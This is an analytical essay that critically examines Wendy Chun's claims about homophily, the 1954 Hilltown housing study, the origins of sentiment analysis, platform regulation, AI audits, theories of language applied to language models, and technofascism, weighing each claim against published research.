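In a 2023 experiment reported in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved toward conservative positions on several issues. People who switched away from it did not move back, apparently because they kept following the conservative activists it had led them to follow. Neither switch significantly changed how much people disliked the other party. A feed can therefore influence politics by pushing many people in one direction without driving two groups apart.

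These studies cover different platforms and years, but together they support Chun's account of profitable outrage more than her account of similarity. Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg raise a further difficulty in *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025). They simulated a platform where 500 artificial users, run by a language model, could post, repost and follow. The platform had no recommender system that learned users' tastes, yet the users formed partisan clusters and a few accounts got most of the attention. They tried six remedies, with modest results at best. Time-ordered feeds spread attention more evenly but made extreme voices more prominent. The simulation shows that following and reposting could be enough to segregate a network, but it doesn't establish that they are enough on real platforms, because artificial users may exaggerate the partisanship in the text they learned from.

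Following and reposting are also designed features. *Homophily* (Kurgan, Brawley et al., 2019), an essay Chun co-wrote, presents a simpler model in which a network grows by linking friends of friends. A mixed network becomes segregated if links between unlike people are improbable, and stays mixed if they are likely. The modelers chose those probabilities themselves, so the model can show how a design could segregate people, but not whether Facebook's does.

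Chun does not blame technology alone. In the Simon Fraser lecture she discussed *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary, and its picture of users as the marionettes of "evil tech dudes". According to Hilstob's summary for Simon Fraser University, she said that this view and the reply that hatred is old and blaming technology distracts from it "are part of the same chorus". When an audience member asked whether a better internet was possible, she answered that a better world would have to come first. Her answer implies that platforms are one cause among several, a more cautious position than the slogan about polarization.

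### The Hilltown study

The history Chun tells most often is about Addison Terrace, a public housing project in Pittsburgh. The Columbia University sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton gave it the code name Hilltown in their 1954 essay "Friendship as Social Process", which introduced the word "homophily" in print. They also coined "heterophily", for friendship between people who differ, and called the question of whether birds of a feather flock together "egregiously misleading". The word "homophily" appeared decades too late to have the link to early eugenics that Communitech's article describes. That passage is about the respondent Bri Wiens, not Chun.

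About half the residents were Black and half white, and the housing authority kept them in separate buildings or, in one case, on separate floors. Researchers interviewed someone from almost every household. Lazarsfeld and Merton used three of the questions: who the resident's three closest friends were, whether Black and white people should live together in housing projects, and whether the races got along in this one. The answers divided the white residents into three groups. The table combines the groups' sizes from Kurgan and colleagues with the friendship figures that Chun gave Solomun.

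| White residents | Should live together? | Get along? | Share | Close friends, compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Yes | Yes | 34% | 43% more liberals, 53% fewer illiberals |
| Ambivalents | No | Yes | 45% | No clear preference |
| Illiberals | No | No | 21% | 30% more illiberals, 39% fewer liberals |

Chun told Solomun that Merton, Patricia Salter West and Marie Jahoda, in a longer report they never published, discounted the illiberals' preference for each other because it rested on fewer than fifteen friendships. This is correct. *Living In/difference, or How to Imagine Ambi-valent Networks* (Albrecht, Chun and Kurgan, 2021) gives the archival count as 12 friendships, where chance would have produced 9. That difference is well within random variation. But Merton, West and Jahoda's caution applies only to friendships that involve illiberals, so Chun's criticism removes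 that half of the finding but not the larger figure, the liberals' 43 percent.

The figures have also become garbled in retelling. On The Good Robot, Chun said that illiberals had chosen too many liberals, when they had chosen too few. Kurgan and colleagues' essay reports that 45 percent of liberals' friendships were with other liberals. Against a share of 34 percent, that is an excess of about a third, not 43 percent. The essay's figures for illiberals imply an excess of 14 percent, but the archive's 12 and 9 fit the published 30 percent instead. The essay's percentages are probably wrong.

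Chun's objection to the treatment of Black residents is stronger. Lazarsfeld and Merton left out their answers, explaining in a footnote that too few of those with friends in Hilltown were illiberal or ambivalent. There is a mathematical reason for this, since 88 percent of Black residents were liberals, and even those who befriended only liberals would have exceeded chance by less than 14 percent. But Albrecht and colleagues point to 28 friendships in which a Black liberal named an ambivalent resident and 22 in which an ambivalent resident named a liberal, both more than the 12 that Lazarsfeld and Merton kept for white illiberals. Albrecht and colleagues also found no table in the archive that grouped Black and white residents by their values. Lazarsfeld and Merton's study therefore could not show whether shared values brought people together across race.

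Chun said on The Good Robot that the researchers "also got rid of" the white ambivalents. The 1954 essay does report their friendships, but its second half, in which Lazarsfeld built a general model, treats ambivalence as a temporary state that people must leave. According to another footnote, the near-total separation by race held only for the closest friends, and many other relationships crossed racial lines. Residents named 1,935 friends, 55 percent of whom lived outside the project, and the researchers analyzed only about 650 of the friendships. The unpublished report concluded that homophily was "not a fixed tendency" but depended on social conditions.

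Whether today's platforms inherited anything from Hilltown is less certain. In their review *Homophily in Social Networks*, McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001) call the 1954 essay the "classic citation" but note that researchers had seen the same pattern among schoolchildren by 1929. Chun objects that network scientists turned a qualified finding from a segregated project into a law of human preference, which "launders hate into love". The review does name geography as the most basic cause of homophily, but according to Albrecht and colleagues, it attributes racial divisions to personal choice and leaves out discrimination.

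Recommender systems need a different assumption. GroupLens, which recommended online news articles in 1994, was based on the assumption that people who had agreed in the past would probably agree again. This is a claim about taste that would hold even if similar people never became friends. Chun also lists nearest-neighbor classification, which labels a case based on the most similar known cases, among the methods that presume homophily. Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges described the method in 1951, three years before the Hilltown essay. The Hilltown history bears most directly on network science and on features that suggest new friends. For other recommender systems, it is closer to an analogy.

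### Sentiment analysis and the wartime camps

Chun traces a second technique, sentiment analysis, to wartime research on a confined population. This software estimates whether a text expresses approval or disapproval. According to Hilstob, she said in the Simon Fraser lecture that it was developed in the camps where the United States interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War, to help manage people in occupied lands. Communitech reported that at Waterloo she traced it to workplaces as well as the camps.

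The wartime research Chun describes took place at Poston, a camp in Arizona on the Colorado River Indian Reservation, where the psychiatrist Alexander Leighton led a team from June 1942 to September 1943. His book *The Governing of Men* (1945) examined a strike there and drew lessons for governing occupied areas. His researchers asked which sentiments predominated, which groups held them and which would be easiest to change. Leighton also cited studies of factory workers by the management researcher Fritz Roethlisberger, which explains Chun's reference to workplaces.

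But Leighton's team studied sentiment by living among people and interviewing them, and Chun's article does not show that the software developed from that work. In a note, Chun says that sentiment analysis is now a key computing technique and cites a 2019 survey of the field. *The Evolution of Sentiment Analysis* (2016), a review of 6,996 papers, traces the field to public opinion research at the start of the twentieth century and work by computational linguists in the 1990s. The field grew quickly once the web supplied large numbers of opinions. In an influential early paper, *Thumbs Up?* (2002), Bo Pang, Lillian Lee and Shivakumar Vaithyanathan trained programs on film reviews, using the reviewers' ratings as the correct answers.

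Leighton's work and sentiment analysis software share the word "sentiment" and sometimes a purpose, since companies and governments also use the software to manage people. The two can be compared on that basis, but it doesn't show that the method was developed in the camps. The documented connection is between Poston and Hilltown. Merton, West and Jahoda cited Leighton's book when they explained why their housing study did not need his kind of participant observers.

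### Living in difference

Chun draws her alternative to homophily from the residents whom the Hilltown analysis left out. On the Cogut podcast she called it indifference, meaning "living in difference" rather than a lack of care. She told Digital Alchemy that Black residents supported mixed housing because it was the first time anyone had offered them equal homes. In a 1946 interview that Chun quotes, one woman said she would welcome any white people who wanted to come but was "not going to go out of [her] way" to bring them.

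The survey partly supports this picture. Chun reports that 87 percent of all residents thought the races got along, and that a quarter of white residents had friends of the other race. Albrecht and colleagues report that 60 percent said relations had stayed about the same since they moved in, and 30 percent said relations had improved. The apartments had hot water, refrigerators and gas stoves, which many residents had never had before. Women of both races met in the shared laundries, where they also quarreled over whose turn it was. Chun includes such facilities in what she calls "a caring kind of indifference", because they let people live alongside each other without having to be friends.

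The residents' indifference may also reflect how few choices they had. White families tended to leave as their incomes rose, with help from federally insured mortgages that were effectively closed to Black families. Albrecht and colleagues ask whether Black residents felt free to tell the interviewers what they thought. They also drew maps of the residents' friendships in which ambivalent people fill much of the network. Because the friendship records are lost, they assigned the friendships at random, so the maps illustrate their idea but cannot test it.

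Chun told Solomun that platforms lack what the political theorist Danielle Allen calls talking to strangers. Larooij and Törnberg tried something similar in their simulation by showing artificial users more posts from the other party, but this had little effect. Addison Terrace suggests a different approach, since its residents dealt with each other over laundry and cleaning duties without needing to read one another's opinions first.

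## What Chun says about the humanities, language models and technofascism

Chun told the Cogut Institute for the Humanities podcast that technology usually contains "bad social sciences or bad humanities", rather than no humanities at all. She also raised this problem at Waterloo, and her usual example of it is homophily.

Her other example on the podcast was history. She said that machine learning depends on "a really retrograde notion of history", which the critic Walter Benjamin called homogeneous, empty time. In this view, past, present and future follow one another in an even line, so the future cannot differ radically from the past. Here Chun restates her objection to testing models on old records as an objection to a theory. But a developer who trains a model on last year's sales needs no theory of history to assume that a pattern will last, and may retrain the model when the pattern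 changes. Homophily is a better example, because network scientists did take it from sociology.

### Teaching and research

On Digital Alchemy, Chun proposed courses that several departments would teach together. For instance, a statistician, a social scientist and a specialist in psychoanalysis could teach a course on correlation and ask what the idea "both opens up and closes down". She also wants humanities students to take physics and statistics. Her institute offers no such courses because it does research, not teaching.

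At Brown, Chun taught a large lecture course on digital media to students from engineering to the arts. Every year, she said, some computer science students about to leave for Silicon Valley were terrified of losing their political commitments there. She thought one course would not be enough and that universities should support these students after they graduate. She gave no evidence that teaching engineers alongside other students changes what the engineers later build, and judging by her own story, employers may matter more.

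Chun also told the Cogut podcast that a collaboration at Brown began when the university brought her together with the head of computer science and a biostatistician who worked on AIDS. The biostatistician said that they could show almost any correlation but couldn't know which ones were true. Chun replied that even a true finding may not lead anyone to act, as with climate change, and the three made that their shared problem.

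The Data Fluencies Project, which Chun leads with money from the Mellon Foundation, brings together groups that had been working separately, including Indigenous media researchers, artists and data scientists. In the interview with Solomun, Chun said that "fluency" goes beyond literacy because it includes making things with data and resisting some uses of it. According to Chun and Solomun, the project planned to study how misleading and discriminatory information spreads, run public night schools and community data centers, and build language software for communities that existing systems serve badly. That is the closest Chun comes in the interviews to the book's fifth aim, building alternatives, but in 2023 she was describing plans and had no results to report.

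### Platform rules and AI audits

Public Policy Forum's *Canadian Commission on Democratic Expression* (2021) lists Chun and Beverley McLachlin, a former chief justice of Canada, among nine commissioners who would study how to protect public debate online. Chun told Digital Alchemy that the work was "both daunting and wonderful", partly because she saw "the efficacy of structures that you've been critiquing".

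In *Final Report 2022*, Anderson, Chun and colleagues (2022) rejected the idea that platforms distribute information neutrally. They recommended a federal regulator with powers to investigate and audit platforms, a public archive of all digital advertisements and a right for users to take their data elsewhere. Platforms would also have to share data at three levels. The public would get the least, researchers and journalists more, and a few specialized projects the most sensitive data, under strict safeguards.

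Data access matters for Chun's claims about segregation, because the largest experiments on Facebook's feed needed Meta's cooperation. But the commission's proposals are milder than her book. They would clarify when a platform is liable for harm that its recommender system amplifies, but they would not stop it from sorting users by similarity. Nine people wrote the report together, so it doesn't show which proposals were Chun's. The Online Harms Act, a government bill of February 2024, would have created a new regulator and required platforms to act responsibly, but it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

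Chun made her clearest statement on regulating AI in her next policy role, as chair of a panel on AI audits for the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland. An audit checks what a system does and whom it affects. In IPIE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a press release, Chun said that current audits "fail to capture the global and local impacts of these technologies". She compared AI companies with oil and tobacco companies, which society does not leave to check themselves. The panel wants independent auditors who have full access to models and data and publish their findings. That access would help with the problem Chun sees in accuracy figures, since an auditor who sees only the figure can't tell what the old records measured.

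The panel's first review, which IPIE published in August 2024, found that most audits take place in North America and Europe and examine effects there. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards A Global AI Auditing Framework* (2025) quotes the final report on auditors' neglect of insecure work and of Indigenous peoples' control over their data.

In the press release, Chun used the word "catastrophic" about the Gulf oil spill and the health effects of smoking, not about AI. She has made no known public statement on whether AI could escape human control or cause human extinction.

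### Language models and theories of language

In "Large Language Models and the Returns of Critical Theory", a lecture she has given since June 2025, Chun applies the argument about bad humanities to "ethical AI". The abstract for the Copenhagen lecture, on the Pioneer Centre for AI website, calls outsourcing ethics to the humanities "increasingly bankrupt and problematic". The longer abstract from VCU gives two reasons. Treating the humanities as inherently ethical reduces them to a few philosophers, such as Kant and Mill, and ignores recent work that has pushed the humanities to become more ethical. It also lets technology companies treat ethics as someone else's job.

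Chun would start instead from what critical theory shares with natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with text. Leuphana University Lüneburg's abstract for the July 2026 lecture describes language models as "a posthuman writing technology" and proposes that the two fields work together on better ones. No recording of any version of the lecture has surfaced. The abstracts mention two ideas that the fields share, but name no theorist of language and give no examples.

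The first idea is that "value stems from difference". It matches the teaching of Ferdinand de Saussure, the Swiss linguist whose *Course in General Linguistics* appeared in 1916. Saussure compared the English word "sheep" with the French "mouton", which covers both the animal and its meat. English has a separate word for the meat, "mutton", so "sheep" has a narrower value than "mouton" even when both refer to the same animal.

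Programs represent words as lists of numbers, called *word vectors*, and these also depend on the other words in use. Suppose a program counts how often three words appear near "field" and near "plate":

| Word | Near "field" | Near "plate" |
|---|---|---|
| sheep | 9 | 1 |
| mutton | 1 | 9 |
| lamb | 5 | 5 |

The program scores the similarity of two words by the angle between their lists. The score is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and 0 if the words share no contexts. "Sheep" scores 0.78 with "lamb" and 0.22 with "mutton". If English speakers stopped using "mutton" and said "sheep" for the meat too, the value of the word "sheep" would change even though the animal had not. The counts for "sheep" would become 10 and 10, and its score with "lamb" would rise to 1.

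Other scholars have also noticed this similarity. *Deconstructing Word Embedding Models* (Varma, 2019) compares word vectors with Saussure's claim that language consists of differences. Leif Weatherby, whom Robin Manley interviewed for the Journal of the History of Ideas blog, argues in *Language Machines* (2025) that language models correspond to theories in the structuralist tradition, which Saussure began.

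Word vectors mainly record similar use, whereas Saussure stressed opposition. "Hot" and "cold" appear in similar sentences, so programs often place them close together. Older programs also gave each word a single vector, while language models give "bank" different vectors in a sentence about rivers and one about loans. For this reason, *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings* (2021) calls it an oversimplification to label all word vectors structuralist. The paper also notes that advances in computing have paralleled the criticisms of structuralism. This is good support for the "déjà vu" that Chun's abstracts attribute to critical theorists, but it does not show that engineers learned from the critics.

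A deeper objection concerns Saussure's idea of the sign, which joins a signifier (a sound or written form) to a signified (a concept). In *Putting Humanities in the Loop* (University of California Press, 2026), an interview that does not mention Chun, the literary scholar Lauren Goodlad argues that language models train on signifiers alone. Goodlad thinks critics should study how people use language, including their "desire to say" something. *Language Models as Semiotic Machines* (2024) instead locates the signified in the vector that a model assigns to each piece of text. Many models now also train on images, or on programming tasks where the code must pass a test, so they no longer learn from text alone. This weakens Goodlad's claim about signifiers more than the claim about the desire to say something.

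Saussure may also be wrong about human language. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) criticizes the debate over these models for relying on contestable theories, including Saussure's "system of signs". If his theory is wrong, we can learn little about how people speak from any likeness between it and the models.

The second shared idea is "the mapping of latent and manifest spaces". Sigmund Freud distinguished a dream's manifest content, which the dreamer remembers, from its latent content, the thoughts behind it. For example, he read dreams of missing a train as reassurance for someone afraid of dying, because departure stood for death. In statistics, a latent variable is an unrecorded variable that an analyst infers from recorded ones.

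To continue "the keys to the cabinet" with "are", a language model must keep track of the plural subject, even though the nearest noun is singular. The words are visible in the text, while the information that the subject is plural is in vectors, the lists of numbers inside the model. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) describes a common test in which researchers train a second program to detect this kind of information from the vectors. If the program succeeds, this shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

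Chun had already made this comparison on the Cogut podcast, where she called big data "the bastard child of eugenics and psychoanalysis". She said both use a visible X to reach a hidden Y. She added that the relationships in big data tend to be linear, whereas psychoanalysis follows more complex ones, such as condensation, where one image stands for several thoughts. That contrast does not hold for language models, whose many layers can represent highly nonlinear relationships.

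The comparison with Freud also fails because the latent content is hidden for different reasons. Freud thought that the mind disguises wishes it cannot accept, but a model's inner numbers are merely hard to interpret. Researchers can change those numbers and see whether the output changes, which an analyst cannot do with a dream.

According to the abstracts, these similarities help explain the limitations of generative AI, but the abstracts do not specify which ones. Chun has been more specific in work with Stephanie Dick, a historian of science, and Matt Canute, a postgraduate researcher. AlgoSoc's *AI and the (Re)Shaping of Intelligence* (2025) announced an online seminar by the three for 14 May 2025 but gave only the title and speakers. They had already written *How AI Sets Limits for Human Aspiration*, an essay on a similar theme in Issues in Science and Technology. In it, they argue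 that people are redefining intelligence as whatever AI can do. Developers measure models on standardized exams, treat fairness as a mathematical constraint and reduce play to making legal moves in order to win.

The essay's point about fairness fits the dispute over COMPAS, where the formulas took the arrest rates as given. Its claim that institutions are abandoning such exams because they perpetuate inequality is only partly true. Dartmouth restored its test requirement for undergraduate admission in 2024, arguing that scores helped it find able applicants from poorer families. Dick, Chun and Canute also write that people accept an AI's result as true only if they recognize it from past values or experience. That may describe how readers judge an essay, but a proof checker accepts a mathematical proof if every step follows, even if the argument is unfamiliar.

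### Technofascism

Chun gave her Berlin keynote in September 2025 at Haus der Kulturen der Welt (HKW), an arts center that was holding an exhibition on fascism around the world. The abstract from HKW, the only record of the keynote to have surfaced, names several links between the technology industry and fascism:

- social media algorithms that gather angry users into clusters
- dreams of replacing almost all workers with AI
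- "gurus" of the dark enlightenment, an antidemocratic current among some technologists, who debate how to dispose of an unwanted 99 percent
- open calls to destroy democratic systems

Only the first is a technical system. The others are ambitions and political ideas, which are evidence of what some people in or around the industry want but not of how software affects its users. In the keynote, Chun was also due to examine how machine learning algorithms "train" the people who use them. The experiment on X's feed may be an example, because the algorithm's influence persisted after people stopped using it, but the shifts in opinion it produced were far from fascism.

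According to the abstract, today's fascism differs from earlier kinds because its aim is escape. Its leaders want to "separate and flee a dying planet in the name of freedom" rather than build mass movements. The investor Peter Thiel expressed a similar view in "The Education of a Libertarian" (2009). He wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible, and he looked for a way out of politics in cyberspace, outer space and settlements at sea.

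One could object to the word "fascism" because of this difference. In *The Anatomy of Fascism* (2004), the historian Robert Paxton defined fascism as including a mass-based party of nationalist militants. By that standard, rich people who want to leave society may be antidemocratic, but they are not fascists unless they ally with such a movement. Paxton accepted the word for Donald Trump only after a crowd attacked the US Capitol in January 2021.

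Cosmin Costinaș, a curator of the exhibition, raised a related difficulty in an essay for HKW. Earlier fascists exalted war, while some politicians now called fascist campaign on peace, and many social activities have become solitary. Costinaș answers that fascism is better understood as a set of symptoms that reflect different crises. This view allows for fascism without mass meetings, but it also makes it harder to say which antidemocratic politics are not fascist.

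Chun ends the abstract by asking how far "existing technical systems and logics drive global fascisms", but does not answer the question there. Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *Silicon Valley's Fascistic World-Building/World-Razing* (2025), a seminar notice, offers a competing explanation, in which present-day fascism is both a reaction to the power of finance and a continuation of it. If that is right, the industry's politics and its products may both result from the same economic change. Fascists took power in Italy in 1922 and in Germany in 1933 without social media or AI. Present systems could still make such movements more likely, but testing this would require comparing places with similar economies and different exposure to the technology.
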